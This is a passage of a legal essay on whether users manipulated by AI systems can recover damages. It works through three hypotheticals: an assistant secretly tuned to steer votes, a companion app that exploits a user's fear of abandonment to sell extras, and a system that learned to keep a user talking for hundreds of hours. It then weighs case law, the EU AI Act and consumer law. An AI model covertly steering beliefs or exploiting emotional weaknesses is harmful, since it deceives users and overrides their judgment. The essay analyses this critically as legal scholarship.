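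The human equivalent of THE BELIEF is a party worker who poses as a neutral adviser and steers a voter towards the party. Most people would think this dishonest, but the voter could not sue for deceit, because she has lost no money. It is also not clearly a crime. British election law, for example, forbids deceiving people about how an election is run, but that ban does not cover slanted advice about whom to choose. Even if it were a crime, her claim would be in negligence, and she would have to prove damage.

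THE HABIT ought to be the kind of case the duty was made for, since the system did something that nobody at the company intended. But its human equivalent is an amusing friend who calls every evening and always has one more story, and that is not a wrong of any kind. The company's lawyers would welcome this comparison, while the user's lawyer would object that no friend has learned from millions of conversations how to keep people talking. Ramakrishnan rejects human benchmarks for deciding whether an AI system has been negligent, partly because general-purpose models do many things for which there is no sensible human comparison. A milder form of the same problem arises here.

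Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty that would not depend on the human comparison. Developers would have to take care not to cause economic or emotional injury by releasing models that violate people's clear expectations of safety. The user in THE HABIT could say he expected an assistant to answer his questions, not to find ways to keep him up at night. But he would still have to show an economic or emotional injury, and a court may not count 300 hours of conversation he mostly enjoyed as one.

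## Whether loss of free choice is itself damage

The voter in THE BELIEF and the user in THE HABIT would both lose a negligence claim because neither has suffered damage. A court could avoid this result by treating the lost choice itself as the damage. Judges in several countries have considered doing so, mostly in medical cases. A doctor who operates without informed consent takes a decision away from the patient, sometimes without leaving her worse off.

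### Courts that have paid for a lost choice

Miassa Ali Daaka entered a hospital in Haifa in January 1988 for an operation on her left leg. Two days later, when she was sedated on the operating table, staff asked her to sign a consent form for a biopsy of her right shoulder. The biopsy found no tumour, but it left her with a stiff shoulder and a 35% disability. In *Daaka v. Carmel Hospital* (1999), Israel's Supreme Court held that the doctors had made a reasonable decision and operated competently, but had not obtained her informed consent. Justice Or, whose opinion prevailed, thought she would almost certainly have agreed if they had asked her properly. The hospital therefore did not have to compensate her for the shoulder injury, but it had to pay her 15,000 shekels (about $3,500 at the time) for taking the decision away from her.

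Israel's tort statute defines damage to include loss of comfort and "any other similar loss or detriment". Justice Or reasoned that running one's own life is part of a person's welfare, so losing control of an important decision is a detriment even if the result would have been the same. He described autonomy as covering where a person lives, what work they do, whom they live with and "the content of his or her beliefs". Read literally, that description covers the voter's complaint in THE BELIEF.

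But the hospital already had a duty to inform its patients. One objection was that awards for lost autonomy would encourage doctors to protect themselves by overloading patients with useless information. Justice Or replied that he was adding a consequence for breaching an existing duty, without changing the duty's scope. A chatbot's operator can argue that it has no comparable duty to its users.

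Justice Beinisch dissented. She believed that Daaka would have refused the biopsy and should receive full compensation for her shoulder. She also worried that judges would use small awards for autonomy to avoid the difficult question of causation. Justice Or trusted trial judges not to do this, and appeal courts to correct them if they did. The same temptation would arise in THE PURCHASE, where a court could award the man a few hundred dollars for his loss of autonomy without deciding whether the app had caused him to spend $4,000.

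The Israeli court later extended the idea to consumer purchases. In the mid-1990s Tnuva, a large dairy cooperative, added silicone to about 13 million litres of long-life milk to stop it frothing too much, which saved the cost of replacing a broken machine. This breached the national milk standard, and Tnuva left the silicone off the label. Nobody proved that it had harmed anyone's health. In *Tnuva Central Cooperative v. Raabi Estate* (2011), the court held that buyers could still claim for lost autonomy without proving that they would have bought different milk if they had known.

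However, Justice Hayut held that people can be compensated for a lost choice only if they feel angry, frustrated, insulted or something similar about it. Survey evidence suggested that about 30% of the buyers had not minded, so the court reduced the group from 220,000 people to 154,000. It awarded 250 shekels (about $70) for each of them, or 38.5 million shekels in total. Nobody could identify the buyers, so the money went to food research and free milk products for people in need. *Yehoshua Klein v. Oil Refineries Ltd* (2026), a Tel Aviv class-action ruling on the website of the law firm Afik, notes that the Supreme Court has followed Hayut's requirement ever since.

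The requirement of bad feelings fits covert influence poorly. The voter in THE BELIEF feels nothing until she learns about the tuning, and perhaps nothing afterwards if she now supports the party contentedly. In a class action, the Israeli court presumes that people were upset unless the defendant proves otherwise. An operator could therefore commission a survey to show that its users were not upset, and it might have to pay less if it had won them over more thoroughly.

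England's best-known award of this kind was made in *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). Karina Rees, who had a severe visual impairment and did not feel able to care for a child, asked for a sterilisation. The surgeon performed it negligently and she had a healthy son. An earlier House of Lords decision had barred parents from recovering the cost of raising a healthy child. The House kept that rule but, by four votes to three, awarded her a fixed £15,000. Lord Bingham said that she had lost the opportunity "to live her life in the way that she wished and planned".

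Every parent in this position would receive the same £15,000, however rich, poor or disabled. The majority did not quite agree on what the money was for. Lord Bingham said it recognised a wrong rather than compensating the parents, while Lord Millett said it compensated them for an injury to their autonomy. Lord Steyn, dissenting, pointed out that no British or foreign authority supported such an award. He thought the majority had "strayed into forbidden territory" that belonged to Parliament.

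*Rees* offers limited help to a claimant against a chatbot company. The law already compensated the mother for the pregnancy and birth, and the £15,000 was added to that compensation. Losing the choice not to have a child also changed the rest of her life. A voter whose AI assistant misled her for a few months has lost much less, and she has no recognised injury to which a court could attach the award.

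### Courts that have refused

William Ewan was 86 when he died after a heart-valve operation in 2007. Nobody had properly explained the risks, and his estate said he would have refused the operation if they had. The hospital trust accepted liability, and the High Court awarded £15,592. His estate wanted another £50,000 for his lost autonomy, but the English Court of Appeal refused in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). NHS Resolution, which contested the claim, gives the main reasons in its *Case of note*. The judges thought the admission of liability and the ordinary damages had already vindicated Mr Ewan, and Lord Justice Davis saw no principled way to calculate the extra sum. According to Deka Chambers' *Can a failure to obtain informed consent to medical treatment amount to...* (2017), the court also refused to create a separate legal claim for invasions of autonomy.

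A court may still slightly increase a patient's ordinary award for pain and suffering if knowing about the invasion made her suffering worse. This helps only patients who are already entitled to such an award.

The tort scholar Tsachi Keren-Paz argues that English courts have compensated lost autonomy for years under other names, and that they can still do so after *Shaw*. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon had not warned a patient about a small risk of nerve damage, which then occurred. The patient conceded that she would have had the operation later anyway, but the House of Lords still awarded her damages for the injury. Keren-Paz distinguishes between people who lost only the opportunity to consent, like Chester and Daaka, and people left in a situation they regard as worse, like Rees. The second group has suffered the more serious interference, yet Chester was entitled to full damages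 for her injury while Rees received a modest fixed sum. Keren-Paz's reading makes sense of some odd results, but it is an argument about what the judges were really protecting, and he accepts that Lord Justice Davis would probably reject it.

In *ACB v Thomson Medical* (2017), Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to treat lost autonomy as damage. A fertility clinic had fertilised a woman's egg with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. The judges thought the concept of autonomy too contested to apply consistently, and they doubted that everyone who loses a choice is worse off. They also feared that the idea would undermine the existing limits on negligence, because almost any careless act interferes with somebody's choices. For example, a claimant who could not recover for distress could call it lost autonomy instead.

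The court still compensated the parents by recognising a narrower interest in "genetic affinity", the biological link between parents and children, and set the award at 30% of the cost of raising the child. A court that refuses to protect free choice in general could similarly protect chatbot users in a particular choice that matters, such as a vote. This would answer the complaint about breadth, but it would not help the user in THE HABIT.

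In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claim over the tracking of iPhone users, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether losing control of one's data was damage. The statute then in force gave compensation to a person who suffered damage "by reason of" a breach. Lord Leggatt reasoned that the damage therefore had to be separate from the breach, such as financial loss or distress. He contrasted this with the judge-made tort of misuse of private information. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a case about newspapers that hacked celebrities' phones, the courts had awarded damages for the loss of control itself, in addition to any distress. The loss was much the same in both cases, but it counted as part of the wrong only under the tort. Anyone who wants to protect the voter in THE BELIEF would therefore do better to create a new wrong than to stretch the meaning of damage in negligence.

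### Lost control over data in Europe

European Union law entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage" caused by a breach of its data protection rules. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people were likely to support. One man, who had not consented to this, was offended by the party attributed to him and claimed compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant must show damage, not just a breach of the rules, but that the damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

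Later rulings made damage easier to show. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), Bulgaria's company register had published a woman's personal details without a proper basis. The court held that even a brief loss of control over data can be damage if the person suffered from it, however slightly, and that she need not prove further consequences. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to someone who knew him. The court accepted that fear or annoyance can be enough if the claimant shows that he had these feelings, with their negative consequences, because of the breach.

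This is close to the Israeli position. Both courts separate the breach from the damage and accept fairly ordinary bad feelings as damage. Awards for lost control tend to be small. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for Facebook users whose data strangers had scraped from the site.

The European cases would help the man in THE PURCHASE if the app unlawfully used his conversations to find his fear of abandonment. They would not help the voter in THE BELIEF much, because the operator gave every user the same slanted assistant and needed no information about her to do so.

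### The American requirement of a concrete injury

A US federal court will hear a case only if the claimant also shows "standing", a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The most important recent decision on standing is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The credit agency, TransUnion, had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people in the class action and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses.

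By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 people had standing to claim damages for the false alerts. The majority said that an intangible injury must be closely related to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, and that sending a false report to a business resembles defamation. It compared an alert that nobody read to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. Congress can create new rights to sue, but it cannot turn a harmless breach into a concrete injury. Justice Thomas, dissenting, replied that courts had long allowed people to sue over the violation of a private right without any further harm.

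A federal law against manipulation would therefore not guarantee the voter in THE BELIEF a hearing in federal court. She would have to find a traditional counterpart to her injury, and the best candidate comes from *Ashby v White*, an English case from 1703. An official had wrongly turned a man away from the polls, but the candidates he supported won anyway. Chief Justice Holt wanted to allow the claim because "every injury imports a damage", and the House of Lords agreed with him. The voter could argue that the operator interfered with the same right. The operator would answer that she did vote and nobody stopped her from voting as she pleased.

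A law that required operators to disclose political tuning would give the voter a stronger argument. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the US Supreme Court allowed voters to sue because they lacked information for evaluating candidates that, on their reading of the law, a lobbying group had to publish. She could claim that she too lacked information she needed to evaluate candidates. After *TransUnion*, she would also have to show that lacking it had affected her in some way, which brings back the problem of causation.

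The other two users have a better case for standing than one might expect. The man in THE PURCHASE paid $4,000, and losing money is a concrete injury. In *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), a federal appeals court held that receiving a single unwanted marketing text is also a concrete injury, because it resembles an intrusion on privacy. The user in THE HABIT lost far more time than a text takes, 300 hours, but he kept opening the app himself, whereas the text was unwanted. State courts do not have to apply the federal rules on standing, so either user could also sue in state court if state law gave him a claim.

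### The case for a separate wrong

In *Shaw*, *ACB* and *Lloyd*, the courts refused claims that depended on proof of damage. A legislature, or a bold court, could remove that requirement for manipulation by making it actionable per se, like battery. The question is whether people have an interest in their own judgment that deserves this protection.

*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) points out that two moral theories that often disagree both support such an interest. Followers of Kant object that manipulation insults people's dignity and treats them as if they could not run their own lives. Welfarists, who judge actions by their effects on people's wellbeing, object that manipulation replaces the choice of someone who knows her own situation with that of an outsider who does not. Sunstein concludes that both groups should accept a moral right not to be manipulated, though he is more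 cautious about a legal one.

The two theories support different laws. On the Kantian view, manipulating someone is a wrong in itself, even if the person benefits, as with battery. On the welfarist view, manipulation matters because it usually leads to worse choices. That is a good reason to ban the most harmful practices, but a weak reason to compensate someone whose choice turned out well. The welfarist argument is also weaker when the manipulator knows better, as when an app manipulates a smoker into quitting. The voter in THE BELIEF needs the Kantian argument, or at least a welfarist argument that voters generally judge their own interests better than a chatbot's operator does.

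Manipulation can be compared to theft, which is wrong even if the owner never notices and would not have missed what was taken. Theft can also be committed against people who would gladly have given the thing away if asked. Sunstein (2025), in *Epilogue*, says that manipulators can take people's time and freedom as well as their money. The analogy works best for THE PURCHASE, where the company ended up with the man's $4,000. It is plausible for THE HABIT, where the company turned the user's hours into engagement. It is strained for THE BELIEF, because the operator did not take the woman's vote, which she still cast. The law of theft also has an advantage that the law of manipulation would lack, since it is usually easy to tell who owns the thing taken.

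In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove list manipulation among the ways misuse of personal data damages people's autonomy, along with coercion, failure to inform them and loss of control. They complain that courts leave many privacy laws unenforced by demanding harms that people can see or measure. They propose that the need to prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. Claimants who want compensation should show what they lost, but courts should not insist on this when the purpose is to deter companies. This supports letting the voter sue without proving a loss, because the strongest reason to allow the lawsuit is to stop operators from doing it again. However, a regulator could also deter operators, so deterrence may not need to depend on private lawsuits.

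Most torts that are already actionable per se have fairly clear boundaries, such as whether someone touched you, locked you in or walked onto your land. Manipulation has no such boundary, but neither does libel, where a judge or jury has to decide whether a statement would lower someone in the eyes of reasonable people. Courts traditionally presumed that a libel caused damage, because damage to a reputation is real but hard to prove. The same may be true of damage to a person's judgment. Parliament later decided that this rule was too generous, and a 2013 statute requires claimants in England to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A manipulation tort could start with a similar threshold.

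A different approach is to keep the requirement of damage and add to the list of things that count. Mobley (2026), in *The Six Harms Doctrine*, proposes six injuries from AI systems that simulate emotion:

- spending care on a system that cannot return it
- damage to a person's capacity for human relationships
- a progressive psychological breakdown
- exploitation of people who are already vulnerable
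- self-harm, suicide or psychiatric crisis
- measurable changes in the brain

Mobley wants claimants to prove these with validated clinical tests, which would reassure judges who fear invented complaints. He also points out that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine, so a company should not be able to defeat the claim by showing that the user knew.

Some items on the list are better guides than others to what the law should add. Courts already treat suicide and psychiatric illness as damage. Vulnerability makes an injury worse but is not an injury in itself. A change in the brain proves little by itself, since learning a language presumably changes the brain too. Under *Rothwell*, the change would also have to leave the person worse off. The first two items are the most original, and they might give the user in THE HABIT a claim if he could show that he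 had become less able to keep his friends. None of the six covers the voter, who has lost nothing that a clinician could measure.

### Is autonomy too broad?

The Singapore court's objection is serious. A careless driver who blocks a road interferes with the plans of everyone behind him, and nobody thinks they should all be able to sue for lost autonomy. Keren-Paz would compensate people only when the choice reflects their deeply held values or has a significant effect on how they live. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Diana Meyers between "programmatic" autonomy, which concerns questions such as whether to have children, and "episodic" autonomy, which concerns what a person wants to do at the moment.

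This would exclude the traffic jam, and probably any single $100 upgrade in THE PURCHASE. It might include the voter, but a judge would have to find out how much her politics meant to her. Someone who has always thought hard about politics would have a better claim than someone who votes by habit, which seems odd because their votes count equally.

The objection is stronger against treating lost autonomy as a head of damage in negligence than against a separate wrong of manipulation. Any careless act can interfere with someone's plans, so negligence would need to limit the kinds of choice whose loss counts as damage. A wrong of manipulation would apply only to people who influenced others by certain methods, which would exclude the careless driver. But that limit depends on how manipulation is defined, and a vague definition would bring the problem back.

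### Does it count the same loss twice?

If the man in THE PURCHASE gets his $4,000 back, an extra $1,000 for lost autonomy may seem to pay him twice for one complaint. The Court of Appeal in *Shaw* had a similar concern when it called the additional award unnecessary. But Justice Or reasoned in *Daaka* that bodily injury and the loss of a decision are different things, so compensation for one does not replace compensation for the other.

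The Israeli court became more careful about double counting in *Tnuva*. The trial judge had treated the buyers' lost choice and their anger about it as two losses. Justice Hayut merged them because, in her view, the anger was how the lost choice harmed the buyers. Keren-Paz suggests a similar compromise when a patient has also suffered physical injury, with the larger award absorbing the smaller one. A court could do the same for the $4,000 and add something only if the man could show that the refund left a real grievance uncompensated. The double-counting objection does not apply in THE BELIEF, because the voter has no other loss.

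### Everyone is influenced by something

People get their opinions from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends, and most could not say where many of them came from. A company may ask why it should have to pay damages for its chatbot's influence when these others do not pay for theirs. Susser and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, answer that ordinary influences do not usually prevent people from directing their own lives. We can reflect on them and take them into account when we decide what to do. A daughter who knows that her father is a socialist can discount what he says about taxes.

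Plenty of ordinary influence is as hard to notice as manipulation by an AI system, such as an accent that makes a speaker sound clever. The law of battery faces a similar problem, because everyone gets bumped in crowds. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), an English court explained that battery does not extend to contact that is generally acceptable in everyday life. A court could likewise ignore the everyday influence that people expect from advertisers and friends. But people have had centuries to settle what jostling is acceptable, and only a few years to form expectations about chatbots. An operator could also try to change those expectations by slanting its assistant so routinely that everyone came to regard the slant as normal.

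### What if she is happy with the change?

The hardest objection is that the voter in THE BELIEF may now sincerely support the party. If a court tells her she has been injured, it seems to be calling her own political opinions a kind of damage. People also endorse most of the changes that good teachers and friends have made in them, and nobody wants to compensate them for those changes.

One reply is that a victim's approval does not always excuse a wrong. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear needed it more and operated on that one instead, skilfully and successfully. Minnesota's highest court held that this could still be battery. But Mohr objected to what he had done. It is harder to see why a court should hear a case when the supposed victim has no complaint, and in practice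 such a victim would not sue.

A user's approval of her new opinions is weak evidence that she wasn't harmed if the manipulation produced that approval. If an operator could use its users' approval as a defence, the defence would be strongest when its influence had worked most completely. Yet a court can't simply disregard what she thinks now and defer to what she thought before, because her earlier opinions also had causes, some of them no better than the manipulation.

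The most useful distinction is between endorsing the belief and endorsing the method. The survey in *Tnuva* asked people how they felt about silicone in their milk, and some of those who were disgusted may have liked the taste. Similarly, a judge could ask the voter how she feels about an operator that secretly tuned her assistant, without asking about her politics. She could support the party and still be furious about the tuning. If she understood exactly what the operator had done and did not mind, she would have no claim. This makes the wrong depend partly on her attitude, which a strict Kantian would dislike, but a court would not have to decide which party she ought to support.

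It would help the user in THE HABIT less. He may well dislike the method once he learns about it, but perhaps mainly because he regrets the result. If the same system had kept him practising the piano for 300 hours, he might have been grateful.

### Putting a figure on it

Lord Justice Davis complained in *Shaw* that nobody had a principled way to calculate the award, and the same problem applies to manipulation. There are at least four ways to set a figure. A court can choose a conventional sum, as in *Rees*, or make the defendant hand over what it gained. A court can also estimate a hypothetical fee, which is what the claimant could reasonably have charged for permission. Finally, a legislature can fix a minimum award, as some existing statutes do.

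Suppose again that the operator in THE BELIEF has two million users and received $500,000 from the party, and that its tuning changed 1,000 votes. (The figures are invented.) A court sets a conventional award of $100 per person, slightly more than the Israeli milk buyers' share. If the court counts every user as injured, the operator owes $200 million, or 400 times what it received. If a survey finds that 60% of users resent the tuning, and the court follows *Tnuva*, the total falls to $120 million. If only people whose votes changed can recover, the total is $100,000 even if all of them can be identified, and the operator keeps $400,000 before its costs. The total therefore depends far more on who counts as injured than on whether the award is $50 or $100.

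To calculate a hypothetical fee, suppose the assistant costs $20 a month and the operator could have sold an openly partisan version for $17. The $3 discount is what an ordinary user would want for putting up with the slant. If the tuning lasted the four months before the election, the voter's fee would be $12 (4 × $3), and the total for all users would be $24 million.

This method has two problems, although it looks more principled than picking a round number. First, no sensible operator would have agreed to pay $24 million for something that earned it $500,000. Second, a negotiation would have told the voter about the tuning, so the $12 is the price of an assistant she knows to be partisan, while her complaint is that she did not know. English courts would probably not reach the calculation anyway. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited awards of this kind to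 cases where the defendant has in effect taken a valuable asset, such as land or confidential information, and a person's political judgment is not an asset she could sell.

| Method | Sum for the voter | Total for two million users | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional award | $100 | $200 million | Arbitrary, and enormous if every user counts |
| Statutory minimum | Whatever the legislature chooses | The same sum times two million | May bear no relation to the harm |
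| Defendant's gain | 25 cents | $500,000 | Too small to deter an operator that might not get caught |
| Hypothetical fee | $12 | $24 million | Prices an influence that she knows about |

Taking the defendant's gain is the easiest method to justify, because nobody receives more than the operator earned. But if only one such operator in five is caught, the expected cost of selling influence for $500,000 is just $100,000. A larger award would likely deter more. Tnuva claimed that its total profit on the milk was 3.4 million shekels, and the award against it was about eleven times that amount. Tnuva complained that this was punishment in disguise, which the court denied.

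A conventional award is probably the best of the four for a single voter. She would not have to prove a loss that nobody can measure, and a modest sum would recognise the wrong without putting a price on her vote. But if a judge awarded the same sum to each of two million voters, the total could bankrupt the operator. It would be better for a legislature to set the individual award and a cap on the total together.

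## Consumer and AI statutes that forbid manipulation

A legislature can protect people's judgment without waiting for courts to accept lost autonomy as damage. It can create a right, let people sue when someone violates it, and set the amount of damages in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and America have begun to write rules against manipulative software, but none of the main ones yet does all three for manipulation in general. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation but doesn't give victims a right to damages. California lets users of companion apps claim $1,000 per violation, but mainly for missing notices and safety procedures.

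### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since February 2025. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if:

- the system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- the techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
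- the person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explained the elements of the ban in guidelines published the same month, but these do not bind the courts.

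Under the guidelines, a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody at the company intended this. THE HABIT could therefore fall under the ban, although the word "purposefully" alone seems to excuse a company whose system learned to manipulate people by itself.

The second and third elements use language from consumer law, so courts have some experience with them. The distorted behaviour can also be a group's, so a regulator could rely on the results of a sales experiment without showing which buyers the message swayed.

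Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of their examples is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages addictive behaviour, with a risk of suicide.

| Element | THE PURCHASE | THE BELIEF | THE HABIT |
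| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | Yes, the appeals to fear | Yes, the hidden tuning | Probably, depending on what the system learned |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if the appeals work as designed | Yes, if the slant moves votes | Arguable, since he mostly enjoyed the chats |
| A different decision | Probably, for some payments | Yes | Many small decisions to stay |
| Significant harm | Depends on what $4,000 means to him | Probably not | Probably not, without an illness |

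Manipulation is illegal under the Act only if it also meets the harm requirement. Suppose two companies run the same companion app with the same farewell messages. One sells extras for $1,000 each, and some lonely users lose their savings. The other sells them for 50 cents. Both companies bypass their users' judgment in the same way, but probably only the first has broken the law. The requirement is sensibly meant to keep regulators away from everyday advertising, and the Act's preamble adds that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. But a ban with this requirement cannot protect autonomy the way the law of battery protects the body.

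In THE BELIEF, the operator would argue that a changed vote does not damage anyone's health or finances. The preamble mentions those interests only "in particular", so others may count, but a regulator's case on that basis might fail. The Act deals with political systems mainly by classifying AI intended to influence votes as "high-risk". This classification imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but it does not give the voter a claim for damages.

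The ban is also hard to apply to slow psychological harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes how a chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. One example is a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. It would be difficult to prove that the chatbot caused his death, because he was already in despair, or to prove a purpose, because a company that wants a user's attention has nothing to gain from his death. Krook relies partly on a 2023 draft, and the final Act covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, which makes the problem of proving purpose less serious. Causation is still difficult to prove, and more so for the user in THE HABIT, who drifted away from his friends without any single event that an expert could explain.

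In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) criticised the Commission's original draft for covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain groups. Manipulative AI more often hides the intention behind a readable message than the message itself, as a subliminal technique would. It can also find a weakness peculiar to one person and keep adjusting its approach without tiring.

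The legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban in Article 5(1)(a), which addresses much of the complaint about hidden messages. They did less about individual weaknesses. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The man in THE PURCHASE is vulnerable because he fears abandonment, which is not obviously a social situation, so he would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

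### Can a victim of a banned system claim damages?

The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, but a fine from that authority would not compensate the person who complained. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

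National law may entitle people to compensation. In Germany, for example, someone who violates a law meant to protect other people must compensate them for the loss. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a case about a diesel car whose software reduced the cleaning of its exhaust gases at certain temperatures. The court held that the EU's rules on approving vehicles protected individual buyers, even though the rules did not mention compensation, and that member states had to let buyers claim for any damage. Germany's highest civil court then put the loss at 5% to 15% of the purchase price.

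A ban on manipulating people protects individuals at least as plainly as a rule about exhaust gases does. If a court applied the German percentages to THE PURCHASE, the user would receive between $200 and $600. But the court would have no particular reason to use those percentages, and no settled case law yet requires it to award anything. Still, the ban covers a practice that is likely to cause significant harm to *someone*, so the user might prove a breach by pointing to other users who lost much more than he did.

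### Unfair commercial practices

EU consumer law does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which obliges member states to pass matching national laws, forbids traders from misleading consumers or using aggressive tactics. It also forbids any other practice that falls short of professional standards and is likely to distort an average consumer's decisions. A consumer who pays a fair price can still be the victim of an unfair practice if it led them to buy something they would not otherwise have bought.

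One kind of aggressive tactic is "undue influence", which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. This is separate from the equitable doctrine of the same name and does not require a relationship of trust. The app in THE PURCHASE arguably has such power, because it holds information about the user's fears and controls when to mention them. Another factor under the directive is whether the trader was aware of and exploited a circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. This raises the same problem as unconscionable dealing, which is whether a company counts as knowing what its software has detected.

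Since 2022, EU member states have had to give harmed consumers "proportionate and effective remedies", including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract, but they can decide the details. German law requires the practice to have led the consumer to a decision he would not otherwise have made, so a buyer with a one-in-three chance of having been swayed would lose the claim.

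In 2014, while still in the EU, Britain adopted a less demanding test, under which the misleading or aggressive practice only had to be a significant factor in the decision to buy. Customers could undo a contract within 90 days if they had not used everything up, or claim a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how serious the practice was. They could also claim damages for distress. Suppose the man in THE PURCHASE spread his forty payments of $100 evenly over six months. If he could undo the last twenty and a court allowed a 50% discount on the others, he would recover $3,000.

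Another EU directive lets approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop an unfair practice without proving that any particular consumer lost money. That would suit THE PURCHASE well, because the user would avoid embarrassment and the organisation would not have to show which payments the app caused.

Under the existing directive, a trader misleads consumers if it conceals the commercial purpose of a practice, the context does not make that purpose obvious, and the concealment is likely to affect what they buy. Figueroa wants a firmer rule for companion apps that would clearly separate commercial from non-commercial conversation in the app's structure and ban undisclosed promotions in intimate exchanges. Figueroa argues that although the loss from one hidden advertisement may look trivial, at scale the practice transfers a great deal of money and corrupts the kind of conversation that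 users came for. Labels failed in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which supports separating the two kinds of conversation rather than only labelling promotions.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, COM(2026) 1100, to replace the 2005 directive. The draft is a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 member states. It keeps the substance of the old rules and adds new ones on addictive design, personalisation and dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, so nobody can sue under it yet.

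Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the wording comes from an existing ban that applies only to online platforms, while Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. That would include chatbot operators. It is less clear whether a chatbot's words are part of its interface. A weeping cartoon beside the exit button plainly is, but a sad sentence in a conversation looks more like content. A court could probably still apply the ban to a chatbot's words, because it also covers how a trader operates an interface.

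The leaked draft described in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* would make ten dark patterns illegal in all circumstances. They include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made. The itemised ban would fit the case of the man in THE PURCHASE, whose app pressed him to stay every time he said he was leaving.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal defines a "transactional decision" to include continuing to use a service. This counters a possible objection from the company that ending a chat is not a consumer choice. Under the same definition, the voter in THE BELIEF could argue that consumer law protects her decision to keep using an assistant that she wrongly believed to be neutral, although it does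 not protect her vote. A consumer organisation could use that argument to stop the tuning. To get compensation, the voter would still need to show damage, most obviously part of her subscription fee.

Commentators disagree about what the proposal does for vulnerable people. It would recognise vulnerability caused by age, disability, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this for acknowledging that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that being vulnerable will no longer be enough for protection. She points out that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how someone responds to pressure. The wording would help a recently widowed user of a companion app more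 than the man in THE PURCHASE, who may only be lonely in the way many people are.

Article 17 covers addictive design features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another recent one, on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, the draft that reporters saw applied to AI systems that simulate personal relationships to keep users engaged. The proposal therefore covers companion apps, but it mostly gives adults a right to switch addictive features off.

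The European Commission considered requiring companies to disable addictive design features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred features that users have to switch on.

The user in THE HABIT would have a claim if the company had not given him the switch. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, which would make the consumer remedies available. He would again have difficulty showing damage. He could cite the Commission's impact assessment, which includes the value of consumers' lost time in its estimate that the proposal would save them €13.7 billion a year. But the assessment is not law, and a judge might not assign a monetary value to an evening of enjoyable conversation.

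If the company did provide a switch and he never used it, the new rule could even hurt him. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that an off switch should not become a defence for manipulation, and asks whether Article 10 could still apply to a feature that users can disable. It should expressly apply, because the people who most need to turn such a feature off are probably the least likely to do it.

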